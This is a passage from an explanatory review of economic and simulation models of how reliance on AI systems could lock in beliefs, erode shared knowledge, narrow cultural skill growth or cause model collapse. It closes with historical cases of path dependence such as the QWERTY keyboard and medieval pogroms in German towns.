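Qiu and colleagues also simulated the loop with written opinions, using a small language model, GPT-4.1-Nano, to play both 100 people and the authority they consulted. Each simulated person started with a one-sentence opinion on a topic from the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView. The four topics were whether public discourse has become stupider since Donald Trump's first election, whether population decline is good for future generations, whether the Citizens United ruling on campaign spending was the worst thing to happen to American politics, and whether Ruth Bader Ginsburg failed her own ideals by not retiring from the Supreme Court. In every round, the authority saw the group's opinions and gave its own, and the simulated people then revised theirs. Another model scored each opinion on a scale from 0 to 1 between two extreme positions.

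On all four topics, the group's opinions converged near 0.1 or 0.9. On Ginsburg, opinions began in two camps but clustered tightly near 0.9 after 200 rounds. Qiu and colleagues found the same pattern in eight runs with different topics and starting opinions.

This is weak evidence about people, partly because the instructions pushed the agents towards the result. The prompt required the authority to choose one of the existing beliefs, which ruled out any new compromise. It described the authority to the agents as having expertise and specified how much they trusted it. It also banned them from calling the issue complex and required an unambiguous stance in fewer than ten words. Under those rules, a group would have trouble staying near 0.5 even if its members would otherwise have stayed there.

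All the agents also ran on the same model, so they shared its tendencies, whereas 100 people would differ in their memories, friends and stubbornness. The agents never received new evidence either, which Qiu and colleagues would like later simulations to include. Since most of the topics have no agreed right answer, the runs can show that a group converges but not that it has locked in a falsehood. The simulation does show that the loop can work through ordinary sentences as well as numbers. The same paper looks for a loss of variety in logs of real ChatGPT conversations, with mixed results.

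### Why fast updating can make AI advice fragile

*How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) presents the second model, which does not involve growing confidence. It starts from a standard model of social learning named after the statistician Morris DeGroot. Each person receives only one piece of evidence, at the start. Every round, people replace their belief with a weighted average of the beliefs of those they listen to, until everyone agrees. The best possible result is the simple average of all the original evidence, and the "learning gap" is the distance between that average and what people finally agree on.

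An AI system then joins the network. It forms a weighted average m(t) of people's current beliefs, and its output changes according to

a(t+1) = ρa(t) + (1−ρ)m(t).

A low ρ means fast updating, because the output then follows people's current beliefs. Each person i gives the output a weight βi and the rest of the weight to the people they listen to.

In the main example, people belong to one of two groups and mostly listen to their own. If the majority group makes up two-thirds of the population, and people are 41 times as likely to be linked to someone in their own group as to someone in the other, the majority's evidence gets about 79 per cent of the influence on the final belief without AI. Its fair share is 67 per cent. An AI system could correct this if its developer gave each group the right weight in training, but the developer doesn't know how segregated society is or which group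 will rely on the system.

Acemoglu and colleagues therefore ask whether any training weights would improve on having no AI across a whole range of societies. They prove that no useful range of weights does so when ρ is below a certain threshold. Their formulas show why, since with ρ = 0.5 in the example, two patterns of AI use require incompatible weights. If almost everyone in the majority defers to the AI system and almost nobody in the minority uses it, the majority needs more than 89 per cent of the training weight, or minority views will have too much influence. If only the minority uses it, the majority must have less than 13 per cent, because the system would otherwise bring even more majority views to people who already hear plenty of them.

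Slow updating avoids the conflict. When ρ is close to 1, the AI system's output stays close to its starting value, which is an average of people's beliefs before they had influenced one another. Everyone gradually moves towards that value, so weighting the groups by their size works almost regardless of who uses the system. In the proof, the threshold for ρ is 0.5 or higher. In this example, if segregation can be anywhere from 5 to 41, the formulas give a threshold of about 0.98. The system would then have to keep 98 per cent of its previous output each round, and would take about 34 rounds to move halfway towards a new set of beliefs.

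It is hard to say whether current chatbots are that slow, because the model doesn't specify how long a round lasts. If a round of conversation takes a day, a chatbot that developers retrain twice a year is slow, but one that searches that morning's web pages could be fast.

The result also leaves out the main disadvantage of an AI system that barely updates, which is that it would keep repeating old errors in a world with new discoveries. This problem doesn't arise in the model because nobody learns anything after the first round. The test of robustness is also strict, since one set of weights has to work for every pattern of reliance and for some very segregated societies. A system that updates quickly could fail the test and still help most of the societies in the range.

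In this example, if the two groups rely on the system equally and the majority has more than 80 per cent of the training weight, AI makes learning worse at every level of segregation, and the harm grows as segregation rises. Giving the minority more than half the weight doesn't reliably fix this. When people rely on the system only a little, extra minority weight helps at moderate segregation but overcorrects at low segregation. It also does harm at very high segregation, because the groups then have too little contact to correct the system's errors.

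### One global system or several local ones

Acemoglu and colleagues then suppose there are two topics, and only one group has firsthand knowledge of each. One group might know about local hospitals and the other about local jobs. In the local arrangement, each topic has its own system, which learns only from the informed group, and that group relies on it more than the other group does. In the global arrangement, one system applies the same training weights to both topics.

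The global system faces a simple constraint. If the first group has 70 per cent of the influence on every topic, the second has 30 per cent, even on the topic that only it understands. The informed groups' shares of influence on the two topics always add up to 100 per cent. Separate local systems don't have this limit. If the majority is again twice the size of the minority, links within groups are five times as likely, ρ is 0.5, and each group gives its own topic's system a weight of 0.5 and the other a weight of 0.25, the formulas give:

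| Arrangement | Informed group's influence on the majority's topic | Informed group's influence on the minority's topic |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 76% | 24% |
| Two local systems | 93% | 74% |
| One global system | any share x | 100% − x |

The general theorem is that replacing local systems with a global one makes learning worse on at least one of the two topics, though the global system could do very well on the other.

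Much of the local systems' advantage comes from assuming that someone has already identified the experts and trained each system only on them. The global system can't use that information. A single large model would avoid this constraint if it weighted sources differently by topic, for example by giving doctors more weight on medicine and builders more weight on roofs. The theorem is a good argument against treating every source alike on every subject, but it doesn't show that many separate chatbots are needed. Acemoglu and colleagues released the work as a working paper before peer review.

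### How well the assumptions hold up

The most important assumption in the trust-matrix model is that trust doesn't fall as the group grows. With a billion users, the product reaches 1 when both trust values are only about 0.00003, so any widely used chatbot would be above the threshold. If training instead works more like averaging, so that each person's weight is 1/(N−1), the N−1 cancels and the product is λ2. The group then stays below the threshold unless people trust the AI system more than their own observations. Qiu and colleagues concede in a footnote that people tend to give each opinion less weight in a larger group. A poll of five million people may sway a reader less than a private talk with five friends. Mass lock-in can therefore be almost certain or almost impossible in this model, depending on how trust changes with group size.

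Average trust can also be misleading. When people differ, the threshold applies to the sum of λ1 times λ2 over all of them. Suppose 90 of the 100 gardeners have both values at 0.05, while the other ten use the chatbot constantly, trust it more and supply more of its training data, so both their values are 0.3. The 90 light users contribute 0.225 to the sum and the ten heavy users contribute 0.9, so the total is 1.125, which is over the threshold.

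People in the model never talk to one another. Letting them talk would make lock-in easier in these equations, because friends also repeat evidence that came from each other. If each person also places a total trust of s in other people, the threshold for lock-in becomes s + (N−1)λ1λ2 = 1. Five friends, each trusted at just over 0.2, would be enough to lock in a false belief with no AI at all. Rumours do sometimes last a long time, but people also notice when they have all heard a story from the same neighbour. If ordinary gossip doesn't lock in beliefs as easily as the equations imply, people must be correcting for some of the repetition, and they might do the same with a chatbot.

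The model also leaves out fact-checking and any large source of knowledge that the AI system has independently of its users. Qiu and colleagues say both could prevent lock-in, but leave open how strong these forces are. Better evidence alone wouldn't move the threshold, which depends only on trust. An AI system that tested beans in its own greenhouse would make the locked-in belief more accurate, but new results would still lose their influence over time. Fact-checking can stop the loop only if it changes how much people trust the system, as it would if Ana noticed that her last 50 beans didn't fit what the chatbot said and began to doubt it. Independent knowledge can help similarly if it leads developers to rely less on users' opinions, which lowers λ1.

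An AI system could also learn to recognise repeated evidence. In *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops* (2026), researchers trained language models to give less weight to reports that derive from earlier ones. They tested the models over three rounds in which simulated people passed on the model's claims without adding evidence. The training reduced drift and two measures of error by 65 to 77 per cent in a Qwen model and by 79 to 91 per cent in a Phi model. Although the test was short and used simulated people, the result suggests that double counting is partly a design fault that developers could fix.

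Both mathematical models also assume that AI doesn't reduce the evidence people collect for themselves, whereas Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026) model a "knowledge collapse" that begins when people stop making the effort to collect it.

### Measuring which side of the threshold a society is on

Neither mathematical model comes with estimates of its main quantities for a real society. The most direct way to measure the trust matrix would be to track one claim as it passes from a chatbot to its users and back into the next model. A developer could have a chatbot express slightly more confidence in a harmless claim to a random group of users, then estimate λ2 by measuring how much more confident those users became. The developer could then train one copy of the next model on data from those users and another on data from a control group, and compare how confident the two copies were. If the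 difference between the copies was larger than the original increase in the chatbot's confidence, the society would be above the threshold for that kind of claim.

Repeating the test with ten times as many users would show how trust changes with the number of users. If the returning increase also grew tenfold, training would be adding up users' opinions, and a large user base would be dangerous. If the increase stayed the same, training would be averaging those opinions. Outside researchers could do the first half of the experiment, but only developers could do the second.

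In *The Belief Update Gate* (2026), people who received AI feedback didn't change their reported belief in 67 per cent of 7,200 trials, and they were more likely to change it when the AI's answer was further from their own. A single fixed value of λ2 describes this behaviour poorly. But people can become more confident without changing their reported belief, and confidence drives the loop. Ana might keep her estimate of 12 days but become surer of it, so a study would have to measure both belief and confidence.

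For the second model, researchers would need to know how quickly AI output follows public opinion, how segregated people's conversations are, and which groups rely on AI most. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno (2026), in *The social consequences of AI delegation*, add how concentrated AI providers are, how similar different models' answers are, and how often people act on the advice. They note that most studies so far record willingness or self-reported use, and few observe people relying on AI in decisions that matter. They also point out that removing AI-written text from training data wouldn't make the remaining human text independent, because the people who wrote it may have formed their opinions with a chatbot.

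## Models in which AI use slows the growth of knowledge

People who can get a good answer from an AI system have less reason to work it out themselves, and other people then miss whatever they would have discovered along the way. In *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, a working paper from February 2026, Acemoglu and colleagues model how this could affect a community over many generations. They call the worst outcome "knowledge collapse", a state in which people learn so little for themselves that the shared stock of general knowledge runs down. Peterson had already argued in 2024 that reliance on AI narrows public knowledge, as Le (2026) notes in *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* Peterson was concerned with the range of what people know, while the newer model is about how much they know in common.

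### One effort, two kinds of knowledge

To save a sick hive, a beekeeper needs general knowledge, such as how mites spread and which treatments kill them, and specific knowledge of what is wrong with that hive. The two are complements, meaning each is worth more when she has the other. The model uses a strict version of this, in which specific knowledge is worth nothing without general knowledge.

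When a beekeeper examines her hive, she learns what is wrong with her own bees and also a little about mites, which she passes on at the next meeting of the beekeeping club. But she does it for the sake of her own hive. Her contribution to what everyone knows about mites is too small to affect her own results, so she ignores it when deciding how much effort to make. Economists call such a side effect on others an externality.

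Now an app tells her what is wrong with her hive. She examines it less, and the club hears less about mites.

Let X be the precision of the community's general knowledge and Y the precision of her knowledge of her own hive. Then

Y = 1/σ² + λS·e + τ.

Here σ² is how much hives vary, e is her effort, λS is how much a unit of effort reveals about her hive, and τ is the precision of the app's advice. With precision p, she estimates a quantity to within one unit with probability G(p) = 2Φ(√p) − 1, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Her expected payoff is

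U = A·G(X) + B·G(X)·G(Y) − e^k/k.

A is the value of being right about bees in general, B is the extra value of also being right about her hive, and they add up to 1. The last term is the burden of effort, and k, which is greater than 1, sets how steeply it rises. Effort is more worthwhile when X is high and less worthwhile when τ is high.

The community's knowledge then changes according to

1/X(t+1) = 1/(X(t) + λG·n·e(t)) + D.

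Here λG is how much a unit of effort reveals about bees in general, n is the number of people who pool their findings, and D is how much the world changes between one generation of beekeepers and the next, for example because mites become resistant to a treatment. Without new effort, people's knowledge gradually goes out of date.

### The two steady states

Whether knowledge can collapse completely depends on how strongly people reduce their effort when the reward for it falls. This elasticity of effort is 1/(k−1), and its critical value is 4. An elasticity of 2, for example, means that a 1 per cent fall in the reward reduces effort by about 2 per cent.

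Whether scarce knowledge recovers after a fall depends on how strongly people's effort responds to its reward. At low levels of X, G(X) is roughly proportional to the square root of X, so if X falls to a quarter of its value, the reward for effort halves. The effort needed to keep X steady is proportional to X², so it falls to a sixteenth. If the elasticity of effort with respect to its reward is 2, people cut their effort to a quarter, which is more than the sixteenth needed, and knowledge recovers. If the elasticity is 6, they cut it to a sixty-fourth, and knowledge falls further. If it is 4, they cut it to a sixteenth, which is just enough to keep X steady.

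When the elasticity is below 4, the community returns to the same positive level of knowledge from any starting point above zero. Better advice still lowers that level, which approaches zero as τ rises without limit. When the elasticity is above 4, the community can settle in either of two stable states, one with plenty of general knowledge and one with none, with a tipping point between them. If τ passes a certain threshold, the high-knowledge state disappears and general knowledge falls to zero from any starting point.

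The table shows one case with an elasticity of 5, k = 1.2, A = 0, B = 1, 1/σ² = 0.5, λS = 3, λG·n = 50 and D = 0.25. These values are only illustrative, since nobody has estimated the real ones. Each row gives the long-run result for a community that starts with plenty of knowledge.

| Precision of AI advice (τ) | Right about bees in general | Right about own hive | Right about both | Payoff after the cost of effort |
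|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no AI) | 91% | 67% | 61% | 0.53 |
| 0.3 | 89% | 70% | 62% | 0.57 |
| 0.5 | 85% | 71% | 61% | 0.59 |
| 0.8 | 69% | 75% | 51% | 0.51 |
| 0.9 | falls towards 0 | 76% | falls towards 0 | falls towards 0 |

The beekeepers do best when τ is around 0.5, but even then they gain only by saving effort, because they are right about both things no more often than before. A community with plenty of knowledge keeps a fair amount of it just below the threshold of about 0.86, but eventually loses all of it just above that value.

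AI use also raises the tipping point. With no AI, this community would recover unless its chance of being right about bees in general fell below about 0.3 per cent. When τ is 0.8, it would fail to recover if that chance fell below 28 per cent. This is equilibrium dependence in Page's sense, because two communities with the same app can end up with permanently different levels of knowledge.

The decline would take generations. If everyone stopped learning, a stock of knowledge that started at its maximum would fall by half after one generation and by 90% after nine generations.

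### The proposal to limit AI precision

Acemoglu and colleagues suggest that a regulator could add random noise to AI advice so that people still have a reason to learn. If knowledge has already fallen too far, the regulator would first block all advice until it recovers, then allow advice up to the level of precision that is best in the long run. Collapse in the model is therefore reversible if enough knowledge remains to rebuild from and someone can switch the advice off.

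The other remedy is better pooling of what people discover, which always helps in the basic model. But the threshold for τ rises only slowly as more people share their findings. With k = 1.2 and a very large pool, ten times as many people sharing would raise it by about 0.9.

Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, doubt that anyone could enforce a cap. No developer wants to make its own product worse, and countries that lead in AI have little interest in a treaty that would hold them back. They consider limits in particular professions more realistic, because some professions already restrict how people may give advice. They prefer better pooling, which doesn't require anyone to withhold a good diagnosis from people who need one.

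### Identical people and elastic effort

In this model, everyone in a generation is identical and responds to the app in the same way, and nobody's job is to look after general knowledge. Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, objects that real communities contain older experts who teach, check and correct because they care about later generations. She takes the idea from anthropology. In every human population studied, about a third of adult women are past childbearing age and still productive, and much of their work supports the young. A retired beekeeper still has a reason to teach the club even if an app can diagnose hives.

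Such experts would add a steady inflow to the shared stock, so zero knowledge would no longer be a steady state. Even a small inflow can be enough. In the illustration, the community without AI generates about 7.7 units of general precision per generation. At τ = 0.9, where knowledge would otherwise vanish, experts who supplied 0.05 units would keep the chance of being right about bees in general at about 63 per cent. Most of the effect is indirect, because their teaching preserves enough knowledge to make other people's effort worthwhile. The payoff would still be about 0.48, below the 0.53 the community had without the app.

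This seriously weakens the prediction of total collapse, but the inflow might not stay steady. Today's old experts had to examine their own hives when they were beginners. If beginners stop doing that, there will be fewer experts in forty years. Acemoglu and colleagues cite a 2025 model by the economist Enrique Ide in which novices learn fewer skills from experts when firms automate entry-level tasks.

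The elasticity of effort is an even bigger uncertainty. Kallel and El Louadi point out that the case for a collapse trap depends on it and that nobody has measured it. It probably varies a lot. Doctors have to keep learning because of licensing, liability and professional pride, while someone who only wants a spreadsheet to work may stop learning once a chatbot can fix it. Kallel and El Louadi suggest comparing teams that get AI assistants at different times and measuring how much each team still contributes in public. They admit that this would capture only the short-run response, and that it would be hard to tell whether people had stopped sharing knowledge or had moved to private channels. The same doubt applies to the fall in activity on the programmers' forum Stack Overflow.

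People may spend the effort AI saves them on harder problems, which could produce more general knowledge than before. A beekeeper, for example, might use her free afternoons to breed resistant bees. The model cannot represent this because people in it have only one thing to learn about.

They also argue from history. In Plato's *Phaedrus*, Socrates warns that writing will make people forgetful, and later technologies provoked similar fears that turned out to be exaggerated. This is a weak reason for scepticism, as Kallel and El Louadi partly concede, because writing stored the results of people's reasoning, whereas an AI system can do the reasoning for them.

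The assumption that specific advice is useless without general knowledge also deserves more doubt than it gets. It fits an app that reports "mites, moderate" and leaves the owner to choose and apply a treatment. An app that ordered the right treatment and explained how to apply it would help someone who knew nothing about mites. Its usefulness would then depend on whether the app's own general knowledge stayed up to date, but the basic model doesn't give the app any general knowledge.

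### When everyone copies the best person

Knowledge in the beekeeping model has a maximum level. In models of cumulative cultural evolution, skills can keep growing over generations as people copy, vary and improve what they inherit. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich published the best-known of these models in 2004, and *Group Selection as a Safeguard Against AI Substitution* (Zhong, Eisenmann and colleagues, 2026) extends it to AI.

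Suppose 100 apprentice bakers all try to copy the best baker in town. Most of their loaves are worse than hers, but one might be better, and the next generation copies that baker instead. Each apprentice's skill comes from a Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve with a long upper tail that describes the best of several attempts. A typical copy falls short of the original by α, and β measures how widely copies vary. The best of N such copies is on average β(0.577 + ln N) above a typical one, so the expected growth of the best skill per generation is

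−α + β(0.577 + ln N).

Copying errors lower skill, while variety and a large number of learners raise it. If there are too few learners, the errors outweigh the gains and the community gradually loses the skill. Henrich used this model to explain why small, isolated populations can lose complex techniques.

Zhong and colleagues assume that AI reduces both errors and variety. People who use it as a complement ask for suggestions and do the work themselves. People who use it as a substitute let it do most of the work, so their results are better on average but more alike. The table uses the illustrative values N = 100, α = 4 and β = 1. It applies the reductions from the paper's first simulation, in which using AI as a complement lowers α by 20 per cent and β by 5 per cent, and using it as a substitute lowers both by 50 per cent. The table shows skill relative to that of the best baker at the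 start.

| | α | β | Average skill, generation 1 | Growth of best skill per generation | Average skill, generation 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 4 | 1 | −3.42 | 1.18 | 19.0 |
| AI as complement | 3.2 | 0.95 | −2.65 | 1.72 | 30.1 |
| AI as substitute | 2 | 0.5 | −1.71 | 0.59 | 9.5 |

Substitution gives the best results in the first generation but by far the worst in the twentieth, so anyone relying on a short study would misjudge the change in trajectory.

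The result depends on how much variety people lose and how many learners there are. If substitution halved the errors but reduced variety by less than about 39 per cent, skill would grow faster than without AI. In a village with only 20 bakers, the best skill would fall by 0.43 per generation without AI and by 0.21 with substitution, but rise by 0.19 with the complement. In this model, AI therefore helps small communities most, and substitution does the most harm in large ones, where an exceptionally good loaf is most likely to appear.

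### Why substitution spreads, and when groups stop it

In the simulation, people occasionally compare themselves with someone else and are more likely to copy that person's way of using AI if that person is more skilled. Everyone in a generation learns from the same best baker, so a substitute user is usually more skilled than a complement user, by 0.94 on average in the illustration. Complement users have the advantage of occasionally baking an exceptional loaf, but everyone in the next generation can copy it, including the people who let AI do the baking. As with the beekeepers, individuals benefit from taking the easy route while the harm is spread across the community. When anyone can copy anyone, substitution takes over completely.

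Zhong and colleagues then divide 1,000 people into three groups. One starts without AI, one with 10 per cent complement users and one with 10 per cent substitute users. People learn the skill only from others in their own group, and mostly compare ways of using AI within that group. The group in which complement use spreads gradually outperforms the others, and people in those groups begin to copy how it uses AI.

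Complementary AI use spreads only when groups keep largely to themselves. In a single run with 85 per cent of comparisons inside the group, it won. But the printed settings for that run give complementary and substitutive use the same reduction in errors, which contradicts the paper's description of substitution. A better test used 100 runs at each level of separation, and complementary use spread only when more than about 90 per cent of comparisons were inside the group.

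Boundaries also slow growth, because each group has fewer people who might surpass the master. Splitting 1,000 bakers into three separate groups lowers the growth of the best skill by β·ln 3, or about 1.1 per generation with the illustrative numbers. On those numbers, the split still raises growth from 1.74 to 2.87 if it replaces substitutes with complements. Sharing loaves freely between groups and keeping only working habits apart would be better, but the simulation doesn't allow that. If it did, groups that relied on AI could copy the others' best work and would no longer fall behind, so the complement might lose its advantage.

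The model shows more convincingly that a short-run gain can become a long-run loss than that AI has this effect. Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that researchers rarely test Henrich's model directly, and that experiments so far offer only indirect support for their assumed reductions in error and variety. They also mention that AI might speed up each round of learning. If substitute users completed two rounds in the time that others took for one, they would exactly match the growth without AI.

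### Model collapse

Model collapse is the loss of variety and accuracy in models trained repeatedly on the output of earlier models. Rare content disappears first. If a word appears once in a model's training text, there is a good chance it won't appear in the text the model generates, and a successor trained only on that generated text can't learn it.

Le measured this with simple language models that choose each word based on the two before it. The first model in each series learned from 30,000 words and punctuation marks of Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* or Melville's *Moby-Dick*. Each later model learned from an equally large text that mixed its predecessor's output with fresh sentences from the book. In a second experiment, Le repeatedly trained OPT-125m, a small neural language model, on text from Wikipedia articles.

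| Training text | Rare words left, Darwin (12 generations) | Rare words left, Melville (12 generations) | Rare words left, OPT-125m (10 generations) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All from the previous model | 20% | 18% | 59% |
| 10% fresh human text | 49% | 47% | 69% |
| 30% fresh human text | 75% | 73% | 81% |
| 50% fresh human text | 86% | 87% | 89% |

Any steady supply of fresh human text stopped the decline, at a level that depended on the size of the supply. In the book experiments, keeping all the old training text prevented the loss of rare words, so developers who keep their archives of human writing have a good defence, at least while the world stays the same. Filtering generated text can backfire. When Le kept only the generated text that looked most likely when compared with real sentences, 2 per cent or less of the rare words survived, because unusual words look like mistakes.

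When facts change, old archives are no longer enough. Le writes the share of facts that a line of models ends up knowing correctly as

q = f/(1 − (1−f)·c·(1−u)),

where f is the share of facts that fresh data supplies in each generation, c is the share of the rest that survives copying, and u is the share of facts that change. Suppose copying is perfect and 5 per cent of facts change each generation. If fresh data covers 15 per cent of the facts, the models level off at 78 per cent correct. With no fresh data they end up at zero, and confidently give answers that used to be true. Le tested the formula on models that learned 2,000 invented facts, and for the less common ones it predicted their accuracy to within 3 percentage points on average.

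Someone still has to discover new facts. Le draws on Rogers' paradox, a puzzle in the study of social learning. Suppose a correct answer is worth 10 and the effort of finding it oneself subtracts 3, so an independent learner gains 7. Asking a model takes no effort, so the average gain is 10 times the chance that the model is right. While the model is right more than 70 per cent of the time, people switch to asking it, fewer of them supply new knowledge, and its accuracy falls until it reaches 70 per cent. Everyone then gains 7, the same as without the model. People who check an answer and investigate when it looks wrong can do better, because each check brings in new information.

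### Model collapse and welfare

*Generative artificial intelligence reduces social welfare through model collapse* (Baumann, Akçay and Plotkin, 2026) presents a model in which the outcome is worse for some kinds of work. Two people produce something together, and each can do their part themselves, use AI or do nothing. The AI's output gets worse as more people use it, because the AI is then trained on more of its own output.

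In one of the paper's numerical examples, doing one's part by hand takes effort valued at 2 and is worth 2.25 to each of the two partners. Without AI, everyone does the work and gains 4.5 − 2 = 2.5. Using AI takes effort valued at only 1.5, so people switch to it, and its quality falls until half the population uses it and a part done with AI is worth 1.75 to each partner. A person who uses AI then saves 0.5 in effort and loses 0.5 in quality, so she has no reason to switch back. Her partner also loses 0.5 but saves no effort, so the average gain falls to 2.25.

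Baumann and colleagues prove that this always happens when people would do the work without AI and model quality falls fast enough that some of them keep working by hand. If quality falls only slightly, everyone uses AI, and the average gain rises to 2.6 with the same costs. AI also helps with work that nobody would otherwise do, such as transcribing routine meetings. But people who get used to AI for such work may start using it for work they would otherwise do themselves, such as writing a short story.

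They conclude that for any job worth leaving partly to people, society would be better off without generative AI. This conclusion is too strong, because their theorem assumes that AI work is never better than human work and that its quality depends only on how many people use AI now. A developer who keeps old human text, as in Le's experiments, can considerably weaken the link between quality and current use, and the favourable case may then apply.

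Nettasinghe and Zhao (2026), in *Dynamics of Human-AI Collective Knowledge on the Web*, combine the decline of human skill and the decline of AI models in one system. It tracks the size and quality of a shared archive, the skill of people, the skill of a model, and how often people consult the model. If AI writes most of the archive and people learn mainly from AI, then human skill, model skill and archive quality all fall together, and people consult the model more as their own skill falls. This decline does not occur in a simulation with stricter checks on what enters the archive, but that simulation also starts with AI contributing at 1.2 times the human rate instead of ten times, so the result can't be attributed to the checks alone. Their attempt to fit the system to Wikipedia uses page views as a proxy for questions to AI, so it cannot show how much AI wrote.

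### If AI systems make discoveries themselves

In the models so far, people are the only source of new knowledge, which is already untrue in some fields. Kallel and El Louadi cite AlphaFold, whose protein structure predictions are general knowledge that any biologist can use. AI systems have also found faster ways to multiply matrices and produced proofs that a computer can check.

Acemoglu and colleagues consider this in an extension on synthetic data, meaning data that AI systems generate themselves. They add a constant τsyn to the new knowledge that arrives in each period:

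1/X(t+1) = 1/(X(t) + λG·n·e(t) + τsyn) + D.

Zero general knowledge is then no longer a steady state, for the same reason as with Robbins's experts. More precise personal advice still reduces human effort and the stock of general knowledge, but the stock can't fall to zero. In the beekeeping illustration with τ = 0.9, AI discoveries worth about 0.12 units per generation, or 1.6 per cent of what people produced before AI, would make the beekeepers as well off as they were without it. Other numbers would give a different figure, but total collapse clearly depends on having almost no other source of knowledge.

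The extension also holds τsyn fixed while the advice improves. Kallel and El Louadi object that the same progress in AI would probably raise both τsyn and the accuracy of the advice. In their version, AI adds more general knowledge as it becomes more accurate. If this exceeds the amount people stop producing, the stock grows and the danger of collapse shrinks or disappears. They also note that AI could help people share their findings, as when a doctor uses it to turn a difficult case into a published report. Acemoglu and colleagues allow for AI that improves pooling, but find that general knowledge still vanishes at very high precision unless pooling improves fast enough. With k = 1.2, the number of people whose findings the community can effectively combine would have to double every time τ rose by about 0.28.

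AI could also speed up the growth of skills. Go players began to try new kinds of move after AlphaGo, whereas Zhong and colleagues assume that AI makes people's work more alike. Where AI increases variety as well as reducing errors, both changes favour faster growth under Henrich's formula.

Model collapse depends on whether a check outside the training loop can catch the system's errors, as a proof checker does in mathematics. Acemoglu and colleagues expect synthetic data to work best in fields with such checks and to be least reliable where checking is slow or expensive. People would still need to try new ways of raising children or settling disputes, for example, and report the results.

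Even if AI discovered far more than people ever did, individuals would still have too little reason to keep up knowledge that mainly benefits others, including the knowledge needed to judge what AI systems find. The beekeeper could have excellent new research on mites but no one in the club who could tell whether it was right.

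## How long historical influences on culture last

An urn contains one red ball and one blue ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back with another of the same colour, and repeats this many times. This model, named after the mathematician George Pólya, shows how a chance event early in a process can permanently affect its result.

Suppose the first draw is red. The urn then holds two red balls and one blue, so the chance of drawing red again rises from 1/2 to 2/3. A second red draw raises it to 3/4. If the third draw is blue, the urn holds three red balls and two blue, and the chance of red falls to 3/5.

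Each draw matters less as the urn fills up. The first added ball moves the red share by almost 17 percentage points, but once the urn holds 100 balls, another one moves it by less than one point. The share therefore settles at a value that differs from run to run. Every final share is equally likely, because in n draws any particular order of r reds and n−r blues has probability r!(n−r)!/(n+1)!, there are n!/(r!(n−r)!) such orders, and the product is 1/(n+1) whatever r is. The standard deviation of the final red share is 29 percentage points at the start but only about 4 once the urn holds 75 red balls and 25 blue, although nobody has tried to control the outcome.

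The economist Brian Arthur applied this reasoning to markets in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*. If each new buyer makes a technology more attractive to the next, small events can determine market shares instead of averaging out.

In the basic urn, both colours keep gaining balls, but stronger feedback lets one take over. Suppose the chance of drawing a colour is proportional to the square of the number of balls it has. After one red draw, the chance of another is 4/5, compared with 2/3 in the basic urn, and after two it is 9/10. The first colour drawn has a 54 per cent chance of winning every later draw. Even when it doesn't, one colour eventually stops gaining balls. If the chance is instead proportional to the square root of the number, the shares return to half and half, and the early draws have no lasting effect. Whether an accident lasts therefore depends on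 the strength of the feedback, which is rarely known in cultural cases.

### The QWERTY keyboard

A process with this kind of feedback can settle into any of several outcomes, and Page points out in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In* that some may be less efficient than others. The best-known example is the QWERTY keyboard. David (1985) argued in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* that touch typing locked the layout in. Typists learned the layout most offices had, and offices bought the machines most typists could use. On this account, better layouts such as the Dvorak keyboard, patented in 1936, came too late to replace it.

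Liebowitz and Margolis's *The Fable of the Keys* (1990) disputed that the Dvorak keyboard was better than QWERTY. A later experiment also counts against the idea that buyers easily get stuck with an inferior product. Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan set up laboratory markets and found no case in which this happened, according to Jane Takes On History's *Battle of the Keys* (2021). But participants in a laboratory market haven't spent years learning to type, which is what David thought kept people using QWERTY.

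The economist Neil Kay has supported parts of both positions. In *Separating Myth from Probability* (2011), he used probability theory and simple computer searches to test stories about the layout's origins, and found strong support for David's arguments. But in *Lock in, Path Dependence, and the Internationalization of QWERTY* (2013), he concluded that QWERTY and its foreign variants, such as the French AZERTY, were highly efficient solutions to the problems their designers faced.

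The QWERTY keyboard layout appeared on typewriters in the 1870s and is now on phones, which have no moving type. This is good evidence that a standard can outlast the conditions that produced it, but it doesn't show that people would be better off with another layout or that another could easily have won. A claim that AI has fixed some habit of writing or research in place would need separate evidence on each of these points, especially if the claim is that the habit makes the future worse.

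### Attitudes that lasted for centuries

Keyboards are easy to trace because they leave physical evidence. To find out whether attitudes last, researchers compare places or groups with different histories and measure whether attitudes still differ generations later.

Voigtländer and Voth, in *Persecution Perpetuated*, studied antisemitism in German towns. When the Black Death arrived in 1348, many Christians accused Jews of poisoning the wells, and mobs in many towns murdered their Jewish neighbours. Of 325 towns with clear records and a Jewish community in both the fourteenth century and the 1920s, 235 had such a pogrom. The two economists compared these towns with the others almost 600 years later:

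| Measure | No pogrom in 1348–50 | Pogrom in 1348–50 |
|---|---|---|
| Towns with a pogrom in the 1920s | 1.1% | 8.2% |
| Nazi vote in 1928 | 2.7% | 4.0% |
| Deportations per 100 Jews living there in 1933 | 24.2 | 35.6 |
| Letters to the antisemitic paper *Der Stürmer* per 10,000 people | 0.59 | 0.86 |
| Towns with an attack on a synagogue in 1938 | 79.1% | 93.8% |

The difference in the first row looks the most dramatic but rests on very few cases. Among towns with usable records, 19 of the 232 with a medieval pogrom had another in the 1920s, compared with one of the 88 without. One more pogrom in the second group would have halved the ratio between the two rates. But the other measures point the same way, and an index combining all the study's measures is about 0.3 standard deviations higher in towns with a medieval pogrom. That is a clear average difference, but a town's medieval history,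 size and religious make-up together explain only about 5 per cent of the variation in the index.

Jewish communities had largely disappeared from Germany by 1550 and did not return in larger numbers until the seventeenth century, so hostility towards Jews must have survived for generations in places where hardly any lived. Voigtländer and Voth suggest that sculptures, passion plays and festivals helped to sustain it. The Bavarian town of Deggendorf celebrated a 1337 attack on its Jews every year until 1968. People also moved very little. If migration was about 2 per cent per generation before 1820 and 10 per cent afterwards, more than half of a typical town's inhabitants in 1920 would have had direct ancestors there in 1350.

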